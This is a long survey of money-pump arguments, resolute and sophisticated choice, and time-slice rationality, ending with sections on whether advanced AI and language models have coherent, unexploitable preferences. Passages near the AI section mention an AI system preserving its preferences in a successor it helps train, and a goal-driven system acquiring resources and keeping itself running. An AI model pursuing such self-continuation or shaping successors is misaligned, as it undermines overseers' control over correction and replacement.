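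A better reply is that preferences may not be the final standard of rational choice. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) argues that choices should be judged by an agent's more basic desires, which its preferences between outcomes may misrepresent. An agent with cyclic preferences could then escape a money pump by disregarding one of those preferences at the right moment. Thoma thinks this would be a mistake only for an agent that also wants its choices to follow a stable pattern. On this defense, however, resolutions matter little. If the office worker's desires favor watching only one episode all along, she should stop after one because that is what she wants, whether or not she made a resolution. Her resolution makes a difference only if her desires support both of her rankings equally well and she has to settle on one.

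On two other versions, adopting the plan removes the conflict in advance. The candidate may come to prefer A to everything else on offer, or she may become unable to accept the later offers. Gustafsson replies that if she can change herself in either way at node 1, that option belongs in the tree too, like Ulysses's option of being tied to the mast. And if the change costs her $30 and the bribe is $20, she does better to pay the bribe. He adds that people who adopt a plan still seem able to abandon it.

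His point that giving up a cycle does not justify it is strong against someone who defends cyclic preferences, but weaker against the saver, who would be glad to lose the preference that keeps ruining her plans. Bratman's later work moves towards this version, suggesting that when rationality calls for sticking to a plan, it may also put pressure on a person to change her current preferences.

McClennen once suggested that a resolute agent keeps her ordinary preferences but also has a second-order preference for steadfastness, which prevails. Gustafsson answers that anything that influences her choice like this belongs among the overall preferences that decision theory already covers. In a version that takes this into account, the agent simply cares about keeping to her plan. At the last node she compares keeping A as planned with taking C and breaking the plan, and she may prefer to keep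 A. These outcomes differ from plain A and plain C, so the original money pump no longer describes her situation.

Machina gave the best-known defense of letting the past count in this way. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose between them herself. Abigail wins the toss. If only the remaining options mattered, the mother would face the same choice as before and would want to toss again. Instead, she gives Abigail the treat. Machina treats risky choices in the same way. In the problem Lotito works through, Machina's agent includes the risk it has already run in the description of its options, so after surviving the draw it still ranks them as it did at the outset.

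Gustafsson agrees that the mother is rational, but his explanation is that Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes. He denies that keeping to a plan can matter in the same way. By the last node, the candidate's reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply, and he thinks that having adopted it is not in itself a reason to follow it. He also thinks it irrational to care for its own sake about having been exploited, because the lost chance to keep A for free is by then a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal decision theory, which would let agents care about anything. His answer therefore depends on judging that fairness is worth caring about and steadfastness is not, which someone who values steadfastness has little reason to accept.

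The least demanding version is to follow a plan unless one prefers not to. This doesn't help the candidate, who does prefer C, but it helps agents with preferential gaps. Under this rule, if Abraham set out with a plan to obey God, he would not turn back at the foot of the mountain. Gustafsson objects that such an agent has no reason to avoid the soured option. The agent left that option out of its plan only because something better was available, and this is no longer true. In an online exchange with a defender of this approach, Gustafsson said that his defense of separability rules out the approach. Rabinowicz's version avoids this objection because he stresses only that an agent may rationally expect to keep its plan, whether or not breaking it would be irrational. This expectation is enough to make it safe to refuse the early offers.

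Gustafsson's arguments against keeping a plan by default and against caring about the plan itself therefore depend mostly on separability. Anyone who thinks that rationality concerns only the agent at a single moment will agree with him on both. His objections to changing one's preferences or abilities depend instead on the rule that a decision tree must show every option. His objection to acting against a preference would hold even if the past mattered, because the agent could already have taken the past into account when forming that preference.

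### Selves that do not trust one another

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains willpower as a bargain between a person's present and future selves, enforced by her predictions about herself. As *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* summarizes the idea, someone who has resisted temptation before can expect to do so again, while someone who has often given in expects to give in again and doesn't bother to commit herself.

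The discount formula from the earlier example shows how such predictions can change a decision. Suppose an agent can have 30 now or 100 in three days, and the same choice recurs every ten days. Considered alone, the 30 is worth more, because the delayed 100 is worth only 100/4, or 25. But if the agent expects to repeat today's choice on the next two occasions, taking the 30 each time is worth 30 + 30/11 + 30/21, or 34.2, while waiting each time is worth 100/4 + 100/14 + 100/24, or 36.3. The agent therefore prefers to wait, and Gustafsson's objection to acting against a preference does not apply. This reason to wait disappears if the agent regards today as an exception. It also depends on future occasions, so it gives no reason to drink a toxin offered only once.

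The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2004) explained why a single lapse might matter so much. In their model, people are unsure how strong their willpower is. They remember what they did better than how they felt at the time, so they judge their willpower by their past behavior. A lapse lowers their confidence and makes further restraint seem less worthwhile. People may keep useful personal rules because they fear this effect, but the same fear may also make them follow excessively rigid ones, as in miserliness or compulsive work.

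A bad pattern can persist even among selves that want the same thing. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* presents a toy model in which all of an agent's selves share one reward function, and each makes the best choice given its beliefs about its successors. To illustrate, suppose each self can choose a reward of 0, 1 or 2, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Every self chooses 1 as long as all its predecessors did. If any self chooses something else, even 2, all later selves choose 0. Keeping to the pattern is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, while departing from it is worth at most 2. Each self is right about its successors and responds correctly, yet they get only half of the 20 they would get if they all chose 2.

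Later selves would have no reason to carry out the threat that sustains this pattern. If one self took 2, the next would also do better to take 2 than 0, whatever its successors did. The post suggests that the threat would be credible only if the agent saw itself as completely untrustworthy. It also conjectures that a shared self-image can hold selves to a pattern without each having to predict the others. For example, a recovering alcoholic may stay sober because sobriety has become part of who she is, rather than because she has calculated what one drink would do to her later choices.

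### Building resolve into an agent

The simplest way for a designer to make an agent resolute is to have it pick the best plan at the outset and never revise it. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, points out that there may be too many plans to compare, and that later selves may be unwilling to carry out a plan that only the first self considers best. Backward induction is faster, but it can lead to a dominated plan, one for which some other available plan would have given a better result whatever happened.

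In one of Jaffray's examples, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes unknown odds. Suppose it values a $100 bet on red at $33.33 but a $100 bet on black or on yellow at only $25. It has two options:

- It can accept $1 plus a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. The coin makes the chance exactly one in three, so the agent values this option at $34.33.
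- It can watch the coin land and then choose a $100 bet. It may bet on red, or it may take a $2 bonus and bet on black after heads or yellow after tails.

If the agent planned to watch the coin and take the bonus either way, it would always get a dollar more than the first option pays. But once the coin has landed, the odds are unknown again, and the agent prefers the bet on red, at $33.33, to the bet with the bonus, at $27. A sophisticated agent foresees this and accepts the first option, even though it is dominated.

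Jaffray's procedure avoids such results by first generating a set of undominated plans. It assigns definite probabilities to the uncertain events, finds the best plan for those probabilities by ordinary backward induction, and repeats this for many sets of probabilities. It then works back from the end of the tree. At each node, the agent's self at that point chooses the continuation it prefers among those that belong to one of these plans. In the example, this excludes the first option.

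A weaker commitment, to make only moves that belong to at least one undominated plan, already protects an agent from money pumps as Jaffray defines them, in which the agent pays a fee to return to an earlier position. But moves from different undominated plans can still combine into a dominated one. The full procedure prevents this, although it may require a later self to accept something much worse than its favorite option. Jaffray therefore also considers selves that will give up only a limited amount. If the limit were $5, the self that sees the coin land would refuse the bet with the bonus, because by its own valuation the bet would cost it $6.33. With such limits, the procedure may find no plan that every self accepts. The procedure also assumes that all the selves agree on which payoffs are larger, so it cannot help the candidate whose preferences are circular.

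Some doubts about human resolve do not apply to machines. A person can abandon a plan after adopting it, but a designer can remove that ability from a program. The table shows how a designer might build each version and how that affects Gustafsson's objection.

| Version of resolve | What the designer builds | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Acting against preference | A rule that carries out the stored plan whatever the agent's ranking favors | Still applies if the ranking captures everything the agent wants |
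| Revising preferences | A mechanism that rewrites the ranking to fit the plan | Still applies, since the original ranking is gone |
| Losing the ability to deviate | A program that cannot take the other options | Still applies, since the later choices are gone |
| Second-order preference for steadfastness | A separate goal of keeping plans that overrides the others | Still applies, since this goal is part of the agent's overall preferences |
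| Caring about the plan | A value placed on keeping to the plan | Applies only if steadfastness is not worth caring about for its own sake |
| Keeping the plan unless it prefers not to | A record of the plan that settles open comparisons | Applies only if separability holds |

Rewriting the ranking or removing options changes the decision problem. Gustafsson could make such changes unattractive by attaching a cost to them at node 1, but this has no effect if the designer made them before the agent reached that node. The agent is then safe from the dean because it no longer faces the original choices with the original preferences, so its safety does not show that those preferences were rational.

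The other versions leave the tree unchanged, and whether they answer Gustafsson depends partly on what counts as the machine's preferences. Economists often identify an agent's preferences with its dispositions to choose. By that standard, a program that always carries out its plan never acts against its preferences. If its preferences are instead a separate ranking that the program consults and then overrides, the objection remains. Jaffray's procedure combines two versions of resolve, because it removes some branches from the tree and requires later selves to accept less than they could get. Jaffray assumes the selves are willing to cooperate to this extent and does not try to prove that each of them would be rational to do so.

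## What exploitation shows about deciding one turn at a time

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that the victim's preferences are irrational. Rabinowicz draws a narrower conclusion about agents that prefer to be better off and make no mistakes in logic or arithmetic. In his view, such an agent is exploitable only if it both violates some coherence constraint on its preferences or beliefs and makes disunified decisions, settling each issue separately instead of choosing a whole combination at once.

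### A pair of bets

Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a probability of 60% and also gives a dry day a probability of 60%. A bet that pays 10 if it rains is then worth 6 to the agent, and so is a bet that pays 10 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells the agent both bets for 6 each. The agent pays 12 and collects 10, so it loses 2 whatever the weather. It would have avoided this loss if its probabilities had been coherent or if it had considered the two bets together:

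| Probabilities | Decides on each bet separately | Decides on both together |
|---|---|---|
| Rain 60%, dry 60% | Buys both and loses 2 for certain | Buys at most one |
| Rain 60%, dry 40% | Buys at most the bet on rain | Buys at most the bet on rain |

The philosopher Brian Skyrms suggested that an agent open to such a loss must be logically confused, because it values the same arrangement differently depending on whether it is described as two bets or as one package. Rabinowicz replies that a whole need not be worth the sum of its parts. For example, a knife is more useful than a fork, but a knife and a fork are more useful than two knives.

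Rabinowicz supports his thesis with examples, not a general proof. If he is right, money pumps show only that an agent should be coherent if it is going to decide issues one by one. An agent could also protect itself by deciding everything together, but it would have to compare many complicated combinations. When the offers come at different times, it would also need enough self-control to carry out its decision.

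### Offers spread over time

Rabinowicz takes an example from the philosopher David Christensen that works as follows for a horse race. On Monday, an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that by Friday it will have turned gloomy and will give its horse at most a 50% chance of winning. It also thinks that even in that case the horse would really have a 75% chance. A bookmaker plans three offers, and the agent will consider each one at least fair when he makes it:

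- On Monday, he sells the agent a bet for 1 that pays 5 if it turns gloomy.
- Also on Monday, he sells it a bet for 15 that pays 20 if the horse wins. He will refund the 15 if the agent does not turn gloomy.
- On Friday, if the agent has turned gloomy, he buys back the bet on the horse for 10.

The agent ends up 1 poorer whether it stays cheerful or turns gloomy. If it stays cheerful, it loses 1 on the first bet and gets its refund on the other. If it turns gloomy, it gains 4 on the first bet but loses 5 on the other, which it buys for 15 and sells for 10.

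An agent that sees this coming could refuse Monday's bets, leaving the bookmaker nothing to buy back. Skyrms showed that the bookmaker can get around this by offering to buy a bet on the horse from a gloomy agent on Friday whatever it did on Monday, and by adding a bonus of, say, 0.10 for every bet it accepts. Each of Monday's bets then improves the agent's prospects by 0.10 regardless of what it does on Friday, so it accepts both. It ends up 0.70 or 0.80 poorer despite having foreseen everything. If it had made a single decision about all three offers, it would have refused them.

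This agent violates a principle called Reflection, which requires present beliefs to fit the beliefs one expects to hold later. Rabinowicz doubts that rationality demands this, since people sometimes have good reason to expect their judgment to get worse. But satisfying Reflection still protects agents from exploitation when they decide one issue at a time.

The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that the agent never chooses an option worse than another available at the time. On Monday it can only predict what it will do on Friday, so it cannot choose to refuse all three bets. In Levi's view, the bookmaker has merely taxed the agent for its beliefs. Rabinowicz answered by imagining an agent that could settle the whole series on Monday but does not. Levi then argued that ignoring an available option is always irrational, so the loss counts against disunified decision-making and not against the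 beliefs. Rabinowicz thinks this asks too much, because people leave out more elaborate versions of their options in almost every choice.

He does grant that ignoring a second bet when both are offered at once is artificial, whereas deciding separately over time is "a fact of life". A pair of bets from the philosopher Adam Elga illustrates the difference. A bet on heads and a bet on tails each cost 10 and pay 25, so anyone who buys both is certain to gain 5. Suppose an agent has no exact probability for heads, only a range from 20% to 80%, and judges each option by its lowest expected value. Each bet on its own has a value of 0.2 × 25 − 10 = −5. If the agent considers two simultaneous offers separately, it refuses both. If the offers come one after the other, it foresees that after buying one bet it will buy the other to secure the gain, so it buys both.

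### When an agent needs no commitment

Some agents can safely decide one turn at a time. If an agent looks ahead accurately and meets three conditions, it does as well as it would by following the best plan, and it gains nothing from commitment:

- It ranks outcomes in the same way at every turn.
- Its preferences satisfy expected utility theory, so it values a prospect at the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
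- It updates its beliefs by conditionalization. When it learns something, it gives every other claim the probability it previously gave that claim on the supposition that it would learn this.

Suppose a farmer who wants the highest expected profit can rent a field for 15. She will then hear a forecast for the season, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and decide whether to plant a crop. Planting costs 40, and the crop sells for 100 if the season is good and for nothing if it is bad. A good season is 80% likely after a good forecast and 20% likely after a bad one. She has five plans:

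| Plan | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| Rent, and plant only after a good forecast | 0.5 × (80 − 40) − 15 = 5 |
| Do not rent | 0 |
| Rent, and plant after either forecast | 0.5 × (80 − 40) + 0.5 × (20 − 40) − 15 = −5 |
| Rent, and never plant | −15 |
| Rent, and plant only after a bad forecast | 0.5 × (20 − 40) − 15 = −25 |

If she decides turn by turn, she foresees that she would plant after a good forecast, with an expected gain of 40, and leave the field empty after a bad one. Renting is therefore worth 0.5 × 40 − 15 = 5, so she rents. Her choices match the best plan.

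The same reasoning works for any finite tree:

1. At the outset, the value of a plan is the average of its values after each possible piece of news, weighted by the probability of that news.
2. Because the agent conditionalizes and its ranking stays the same, it will value each way of continuing after the news exactly as it does now for the case in which that news arrives.
3. By choosing the best continuation after each piece of news, it therefore makes every term in the average as large as possible. No other way of choosing at those nodes could give the plan a higher value.
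4. This applies to the last choices in the tree, then to the choices before them, and so on back to the first.

A commitment can become valuable if an agent breaks one of the conditions. Suppose the farmer knows that a good forecast would make her suspicious, and that she would then give a good season only a 30% chance. She would not plant, and because she foresees this, she does not rent. By her present beliefs, a commitment to plant after a good forecast would be worth 5. The exploitable agents in earlier examples also break at least one condition. The agent with the two rewards changes its ranking, while the job candidate's cycle and the trader's gap between the egg and the album conflict with expected utility theory.

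Like other sophisticated choosers, the farmer doesn't need to remember her plan, but she does need to remember the forecast. The patient with the pills also had a steady ranking, but she had lost evidence she needed.

The argument assumes that the chance of each event does not depend on what the agent would do afterwards. That assumption holds for a dealer who has fixed his offers in advance, but not for people who react to what they expect the agent to do. Even if Parfit's traveler has a steady, coherent ranking and perfect foresight, the driver will leave him in the desert if the driver can tell that he would not pay.

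The argument also needs a last turn to start from. Gustafsson holds that agents who satisfy expected utility theory and use foresight avoid exploitation even when the offers never end, but they can still do badly. In a puzzle called Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them one at a time. Anyone who eats infinitely many goes to hell. Eating one more slice never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so it always seems better to eat it, and a person who reasons like this eats them all.

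### Selves as separate agents

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that a bad series of choices need not contain any irrational choice. He adapts a story of Parfit's about a Russian nobleman. At 20 the nobleman is a fervent leftist, but he knows that by middle age he will be an equally fervent rightist. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. The two gifts would cancel each other out. His younger and older selves rank the possible results as follows:

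| Result | At 20 | At 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the left-wing gift | 1st | 4th |
| No gifts | 2nd | 2nd |
| Both gifts | 3rd | 3rd |
| Only the right-wing gift | 4th | 1st |

The nobleman prefers to sign when he is young, whatever he will do later, and to give when he is old, whatever he did earlier. He therefore makes both gifts, although at both ages he would rather make neither than both.

Hedden points out that this has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When both betray, we do not conclude that either is irrational or that the pair has made an irrational group choice. Hedden thinks we should judge the nobleman's two selves the same way.

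Hedden bases this on an account of what a person's options are. He argues that an option must be something a person can do and believes she can do, and that her options must depend only on her present beliefs and desires. For example, if a hiker doubts that she can ford a swollen creek, it would be strange to call her irrational for looking for another crossing, even if she could have forded it. Hedden concludes that a person's options at any moment are just the decisions she can make at that moment. A series of gifts forty years apart is not an option at any moment, so we cannot call it an irrational choice.

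The nobleman may still make an irrational decision. If he believes at 20 that he can settle what he will do at 60, he ought to decide to give only to the left. But if he makes this decision and later reverses it, or if he never believed he could control his older self, each of his decisions may have been the best one available.

This is part of a wider view, which Hedden states in *Time-slice rationality*, that when we judge rationality, two stages of one person's life are related much as two different people are. Hedden still thinks cyclic preferences are irrational, but not because they lead to losses. He suggests that it is rational to prefer one option to another only if there is more reason to want it, and there cannot be more reason to want A than B, B than C, and C than A.

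The comparison with the prisoners fits the nobleman better than it fits Gustafsson's job candidate. The prisoners want different things, as do the nobleman's earlier and later selves, but the candidate has the same preferences at every node. People who agree about everything should be able to coordinate, so if her successive selves cannot, the problem must lie in the preferences they share. This supports Gustafsson's view that her cyclic preferences are at fault, but the argument does not apply to agents like the nobleman or the saver, whose preferences change.

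In an online essay, DiGiovanni defends time-slice rationality against the view that an agent should follow whatever policy it would have chosen before it learned its situation. The two views disagree about a puzzle with two transparent boxes, where one contains $1,000 and the other contains $1 million only if a reliable predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. Beforehand, the agent would like to be someone who leaves it. But once the agent can see the million, taking both boxes gains it an extra $1,000 and can no longer affect the prediction. The earlier and later selves have the same values but different information, and DiGiovanni sees no reason for the later self to judge by the earlier self's information.

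DiGiovanni accepts that the earlier self should bind the later one if it can, but argues that merely intending to leave the $1,000 does not do this, just as endorsing a social norm does not oblige other people to follow it. DiGiovanni treats Parfit's traveler similarly. Suppose your mother, who cares about your survival as much as you do, meets you and the driver in the city after your rescue. The driver is frail and harmless, and demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to, because you are already safe. DiGiovanni worries that people overestimate what their intentions can achieve and give up money for commitments they never had. On this view, commitments remain just as useful, but an agent has one only if something will actually change what it does later.

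### Memory, reasoning and reputation

The online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that separability amounts to assuming that agents have no memory. Gustafsson has answered a similar complaint by arguing that an agent has no reason to take its earlier options into account, even if it remembers them.

*The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* (Piper 2014) gives memory a much larger role. Gustafsson had argued in 2013 that cyclic preferences can be shown to be irrational without a series of offers, because Mr. S. would have no best choice even if the department head offered him all three jobs at once. Piper objects that a single choice would only show which job Mr. S. prefers most. His preferences can form a cycle only over several choices, and to avoid a cycle he has to remember what he chose before and plan accordingly. Piper concludes that an agent without these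 abilities cannot choose rationally at all.

The objection to Gustafsson relies on the theory that only choices reveal preferences. Piper attributes this theory to Davidson and colleagues but rejects it elsewhere. The conclusion also seems too strong, because the farmer can choose well without remembering her earlier choices, as long as she knows the forecast. Piper's point is more plausible for an agent that does not yet have coherent preferences, since it can discover a cycle by comparing its present choices with past ones.

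In *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's later book on time-slice rationality, Lenman (2017) objects that the view leaves out reasoning. Hedden thinks stable intentions, like a good memory, are useful to have but not irrational to lack. He thinks the same of reasoning, since an ideal being could arrive at the right beliefs and decisions without it. Lenman imagines Professor Lucky, who forms all her beliefs and makes all her decisions at random and, by extraordinary luck, always gets them right. At every moment she believes and decides what she should, but Lenman thinks she is clearly not rational.

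In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody (2019) asks why rationality seems to make demands that span several moments, without taking a side on whether it does. In one of his examples, a game-show contestant slightly prefers a beach vacation to a ski vacation, so she puts a $50 voucher in the box with the beach vacation. Moments later she changes her mind and takes the ski vacation without the voucher, which looks irrational.

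In another version, she wants a ranch vacation and puts the voucher in the box that has a five-in-six chance of containing the vacation. The vacation turns out to be in the other box, so she takes that one and again misses $50 she could have had, but this time she seems to have done nothing wrong.

Doody's explanation is that people want to be able to tell a flattering and plausible story about themselves, because others prefer to cooperate with those who are predictable and do not lose bets. The contestant who changed her mind could have hidden the change by taking the beach vacation, whereas everyone can see that the bet on the ranch vacation failed. Her present desire for a good story therefore gives her a reason to stay with her first choice, even if rationality makes no demands across time. Doody allows that weightier concerns, such as caring for a sick mother, can override this desire.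 An agent that does not care how its choices look would lack this restraint, and Doody thinks we should be wary of our intuitions about such agents.

### Would advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Some writers expect advanced AI, meaning systems with roughly human abilities or better, to act as if it maximized expected utility. They often argue that developers will work hard to make it competent, which should include making it hard to exploit. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) divides this argument into three premises and rejects all three, though he thinks a weaker version of each may be true.

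According to the first premise, every violation of the axioms of expected utility theory makes an agent exploitable. Bales finds no argument that this is true of the continuity axiom. This axiom implies that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough. An agent that refuses every such gamble would pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of C, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller one. This may seem odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss, because the agent might have ended up with C if it hadn't paid. Bales thinks a capable system could behave like this if, for example, it assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. He suggests that defenders of the argument could do without continuity or assume it for simplicity.

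Rabinowicz's thesis also implies that a system could avoid exploitation by choosing whole plans and keeping to them, even if every violation of the axioms made an agent exploitable when it decided on offers one by one. So if a system avoided exploitation, we could not infer that its preferences satisfied the axioms.

The second premise is that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, and that majority voting can produce cycles. Suppose that on a board of three, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director may have a coherent ranking, but the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies presumably keep majority voting because others rarely exploit it or because its benefits outweigh the losses.

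Bales expects the benefits of being unexploitable to be limited for AI systems as well. An exploiter would have to know a system's preferences and control something it wants. Coherent preferences would also not stop people from taking advantage of the system through fraud, threats or better information.

Making a system coherent also takes effort that developers could put into other abilities, such as understanding financial markets. Maximizing expected utility exactly is computationally intractable when a system represents the world in fine detail. An AI system that helps to train its successor may also have a reason to preserve its own incoherence in that successor. A system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would not want a successor that pays to exchange C for A, because the system itself prefers C. Bales concludes only that development will push AI systems towards avoiding exploitation,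 especially in situations they often meet or where exploitation is a serious risk.

The third premise is that it would be informative to learn that a system acts as if it maximized expected utility. Bales replies that any behavior fits this description. Suppose a system pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. We could say that it has cyclic preferences, but we could also say that it values a banana most at the first trade, a carrot most at the second, and an apple most at the third. On the second description, it has maximized its utility throughout.

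We can therefore draw predictions from the claim only if we also know what kinds of things the system values. Bales suggests that studying current training methods might help us learn this, and that a system's goals may matter more than whether it fits the exact mathematical model. For example, a system that values every chess win equally, no matter when, where or how often it wins, could have a reason to acquire resources and keep itself running.

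## Whether language models have steady preferences

Bales's arguments apply to advanced AI of any design. Researchers can already test language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents, for preference cycles, shifting rankings and impatience. Both the model and the program around it affect what such an agent keeps from one turn to the next.

### What lasts from turn to turn

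A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The program that runs the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set in training that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, call these models stateless because they store no record of one exchange for use in the next. In a chat, the program sends the model the earlier conversation again at every turn. An agent may also write notes to a file or store information with a tool, but the model can use anything from an earlier exchange only if the program includes it in the text.

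The table matches this arrangement to the four things that an agent may lack.

| What an agent may lack | Where a language-model agent can keep it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A record of past options and choices | The conversation or notes | A new conversation starts, or a summary leaves it out |
| A ranking that stays the same | The weights, and instructions in the text | New wording or a random draw tips the choice |
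| An answer to an open comparison | The text, or the weights after further training | Nobody wrote the answer down |
| A disposition to follow its plan | The weights | The model reads its plan but gives it little weight |

A plan in the text works as a commitment only if the model's weights make it likely to follow the plan.

Because the weights are fixed, the same text should give the same probabilities each time. If the agent's choice changes, either the text has changed or the program has drawn a different token. Suppose an agent arranging a trip has a 60% chance of choosing the train and a 40% chance of choosing the plane. If its user asks twice in separate conversations, the answers will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If the agent has already written that it will book the train, it can read this at the next turn and stick to it. But if the conversation gets too long and the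 program replaces it with a summary that mentions only the destination, the probabilities return to 60% and 40%. Perrier and Bennett warn that decisions can be lost or reversed in this way when someone shortens or rewrites the history. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities, sometimes by a lot.

Perrier and Bennett conclude that it is hard to say when two outputs come from the same agent. They distinguish remaining the same agent within a session, which they call continuity, from doing so across sessions, which they call persistence. Several agents can run on one set of weights, and whatever continuity each has depends on how someone manages its text. But if a new conversation handles each offer using the same bank account, the losses still add up, even if no single agent in their sense made all the trades.

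### Why predicting words might produce cycles

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models will remain exploitable however large they become. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected value. A language model that has to choose between actions picks the words that are likely to follow the question. Suppose it is uncertain which ranking of three actions its answers should reflect:

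| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

The rankings that favor A over B have a total probability of 60%. Those that favor B over C also total 60%, as do those that favor C over A. A model that always gives the most likely answer therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Majority voting produced the same kind of cycle on Bales's board of three directors.

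Goldstein finds a similar problem when models estimate probabilities. Suppose that two events, X and Y, cannot both happen, and that the model is divided between three views:

| View | Model's probability for this view | X | Y | X or Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The most likely answers are 30% for X and 40% for Y, both from the first view. For "X or Y", the most likely answer is 30%, because the second and third views both give that figure and together outweigh the first. If the model buys $100 bets on X and on Y for $30 and $40, and sells a $100 bet on "X or Y" for $30, it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same doubts could average the three views to get 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent.

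The argument assumes that the model's answers to related questions fit together, as if they came from a single set of views about the world, and that the model spreads its probability over several views. Goldstein defends both assumptions by pointing to how models are trained. Human writers disagree with one another, so a model predicts their words best by giving some probability to each answer. But each writer is mostly consistent, so the model also predicts better when its answers to related questions are consistent. It could break the cycle by becoming certain of A over C once it favored A over B and B over C, but it would then badly mispredict writers who prefer C to A.

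### How far the argument reaches

Developers can set a model to give its most likely answer every time, but that rule produces the cycle above. If the model instead draws its answers at random, and each of the three questions is asked in a separate conversation, its answers form a cycle 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³).

If a model's choices are partly random, a dealer can exploit it with only two options. Suppose a model chooses mint ice cream over pistachio 90% of the time, and a small fee doesn't change that. A dealer who makes each offer in a new conversation can swap the model's pistachio for mint, then keep offering the reverse trade until the model accepts, charging a fee for each swap. A round trip takes about 11 offers on average and earns the dealer two fees. The model is in much the same position as the forgetful trader with the egg and the album.

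A model that always gives its most likely answer can avoid cycles even when it spreads its probability over every ranking, so Goldstein's conclusion that cycles are certain with enough spread is too strong for such a model. Suppose that A, B and C have scores of 3, 2 and 1, and that the model chooses between any two with probabilities proportional to their scores. It chooses A over B with probability 60%, B over C with 67%, and A over C with 75%. These figures fit a single set of probabilities in which all six rankings are possible, from 33% for A, B, C down to 7% for the reverse. The model is as uncertain as Goldstein requires, but its most likely answers are A over B, B over C and A over C, which do not form a cycle. His argument shows that predicting words can lead to cycles, but it takes experiments to find out how often it does.

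Developers also train chat models by rewarding good answers. Goldstein considers this irrelevant because the model still produces probabilities over words. But he expects those probabilities to be spread out because that is the best way to predict human text, and this reason is weaker once training rewards particular answers instead.

A model that reasons before it answers could write out a calculation of each action's expected value, then be nearly certain to give the answer that the calculation supports. The randomness would then lie in the reasoning, so separate conversations could still end in different choices.

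Goldstein accepts that nothing in principle stops a model from being coherent within one conversation. If it can see that it chose A over B and B over C, it can choose A over C to match. He compares this to resolute choice, and suggests that beliefs and desires may belong to an agent that exists for a single conversation, rather than to the underlying model. He also suggests that people could take resources away from a hostile AI by making it a series of offers. This plan would work only if the AI couldn't see its earlier trades, so notes in a file might be enough to defeat the plan.

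A series of offers made in separate conversations also does not count as exploitation in Gustafsson's strict sense, because the model does not know all the offers in advance.

### Rare cycles and unstable strength

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, looked for cycles in the preferences of 12 models. They described two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk) and had the model reply with a single letter. For the seven models with public weights, they read the raw scores for each possible reply, which show how strongly the model favors one option. For the five closed models, they estimated the strength of preference from the outputs, mostly by asking the same question 20 or more times. Some models favor whichever option comes first or second, so they also asked each question with the portfolios swapped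 and averaged out the effect of position.

Every model favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one with a lower return and higher risk. To test for cycles, Buchanan and Foster took sets of three portfolios in which a model favored the first over the second and the second over the third. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, always favored the first over the third. The others did so at least 95.7% of the time, except Claude 4.5 Haiku, which did so 85.7% of the time.

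The strength of these preferences was much less stable. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two in both respects, so its presence should not affect the choice between them. They scored each model from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the odds between the original two stayed the same and 0.5 means that they changed by a factor of three. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.50, and scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. Changes like these reverse a choice only when the model is already close to indifferent.

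Position had a similar effect. When one portfolio was better in both respects, position never decided the choice in the models with public weights. When the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own standards, those models picked the same position before and after the portfolios were swapped in 42% of cases. A dealer who chooses the order of the options could therefore get different answers to the same question. This effect is not visible in the averaged results.

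Buchanan and Foster also tried three ways of wording the question. They summarized each model's attitude to risk by fitting the formula

value = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a larger β means more aversion to risk. All 12 models were averse to risk, with β varying nearly fourfold between them. For Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, β was between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three wordings. For the older and smaller Gemma 2, it fell from 0.0079 to 0.0065 in a compact list and 0.0051 in neutral wording.

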